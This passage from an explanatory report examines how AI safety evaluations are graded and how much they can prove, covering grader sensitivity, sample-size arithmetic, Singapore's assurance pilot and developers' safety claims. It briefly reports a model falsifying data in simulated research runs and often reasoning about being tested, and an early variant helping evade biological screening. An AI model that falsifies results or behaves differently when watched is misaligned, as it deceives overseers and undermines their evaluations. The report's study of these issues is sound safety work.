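The 78% measures agreement with another model's classifications, so it would equal the true sensitivity only if those classifications were right. If that model missed a fifth of harmful conversations and Claude missed the same ones, the true sensitivity would be about 62%. This matters less for finding misuse that other methods miss, which is the method's main purpose, than it would for estimating how common misuse is.

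### Singapore's assurance pilot

Companies that build products on these models face the same problem with smaller budgets. In 2025 the AI Verify Foundation paired 16 specialist testing firms with 17 organisations that had built generative AI applications, including an airport chatbot, a tool that summarises medical reports and an assistant for anti-money-laundering work.

Human review and model judges were the most common ways to evaluate the results. Testers used each for 13 or 14 of the 17 applications (the foundation's text and table swap the two totals), and used rules for nine or ten. Human reviewers often calibrated the model judges. The foundation did not ask to see the test results, so the pilot is evidence of how companies test, but not of how accurate their graders were.

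Most testers used a few hundred cases. Even with a perfect grader, 300 cases without a failure give an upper limit of 1% on the failure rate, and supporting a claim of "below 0.5%" takes about 600. Catching a failure that occurs 0.01% of the time with 99.99% confidence takes about 92,000 prompts, or 102,000 if the grader has a sensitivity of 90%. In a guest article in the report, Safeer Mohiuddin of Guardrails AI, one of the testing firms, wrongly says that about 10,000 are enough. That many prompts have only a 63% chance of producing such a failure.

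In another guest article, Leigh Bates of PwC argues that getting statistically meaningful results from human assessment is "nearly impossible and impractical". This is too pessimistic for short outputs, since the hand count in the running example takes only 20 hours. The argument is stronger for professional work, where the same 1,260 labels would cost about $108,000 at $86 per review.

The foundation advises using model judges "with skill and caution". It recommends careful prompts, "extensive human calibration", continued monitoring for "silent failures", and explaining the judge's limits to the non-technical people responsible for the application. This advice is sensible, but it leaves the tester to decide the size of the calibration set and the acceptable error rate. The MLCommons jailbreak grades set numerical limits on the flagged rate, but not on the grader's errors.

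The pilot also included a good example of relying less on a model judge. For the medical summaries at Changi General Hospital, the testing firm Softserve compared the extracted facts with a human expert's version. It then ran those facts through the fixed decision tree in the medical guideline and checked whether the result matched the application's recommendation. Softserve used ordinary code for both comparisons, so a model judge's errors could not affect them.

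### Relative and qualitative claims

OpenAI summarises its tests by calling Astra "better aligned" than GPT-5.6 Sol. *GPT 6 Astra the System Card Alignment and What Comes Next* objects that counts of flags on everyday tasks cannot support this claim, and that OpenAI should say "better on the evals" if that is what it means. The objection applies even if the monitor is perfect, because the tasks may not include the situations where misalignment would do the most damage. OpenAI similarly warns that an absence of failures in its tests does not show the model will respect every restriction elsewhere.

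Apollo Research, which tested Astra for deception, was also cautious. In one simulated research task, Astra falsified data in 17 of 10,000 runs, compared with 36 of 100 for GPT-5.6 Sol. Grading errors could not plausibly explain a gap that large. But Apollo had only three days for testing and found that Astra often reasoned about being tested, so it concluded that low rates of misbehaviour were not substantial evidence about the model's alignment either way.

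A graded test can still be very useful without a precise failure rate. SecureBio's *GPT-6.2 Astra Pre-Release Testing Report* (2026) describes a benchmark of requests for help evading screening, a check meant to prevent biological misuse. With OpenAI's separate biological classifiers turned off, an early variant of the model rarely refused. After SecureBio reported this, OpenAI supplied a new variant that refused every request. Only an almost useless grader could produce a change that large by mistake, so nobody needed its exact error rates to see the problem or to tell that the new variant behaved differently on that test.

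Safety cases about the most serious risks mostly state their claims in words instead of failure rates. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (August 2026) includes the claim that "unknown severe pervasive misalignment is very unlikely" in its models. Four narrower claims support it, based on experience with earlier models, experience with training processes designed to be adversarial, the specific training of the current models, and an assessment of their alignment. Graded tests bear most directly on the last. If the grader's accuracy hasn't been measured, that part of the argument is weaker but the other three are unaffected, whereas a claim that the failure rate is "below 0.5%" based only on graded outputs would have no other support.

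Verbal claims are harder to check, since no calculation shows when "very unlikely" should become "unlikely". Developers can still revise them in response to evidence from outside the planned tests. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 rates the risk of catastrophic harm from misalignment as "low", up from "very low", and attributes the change to greater uncertainty after recent disclosures of incidents during cybersecurity evaluations.
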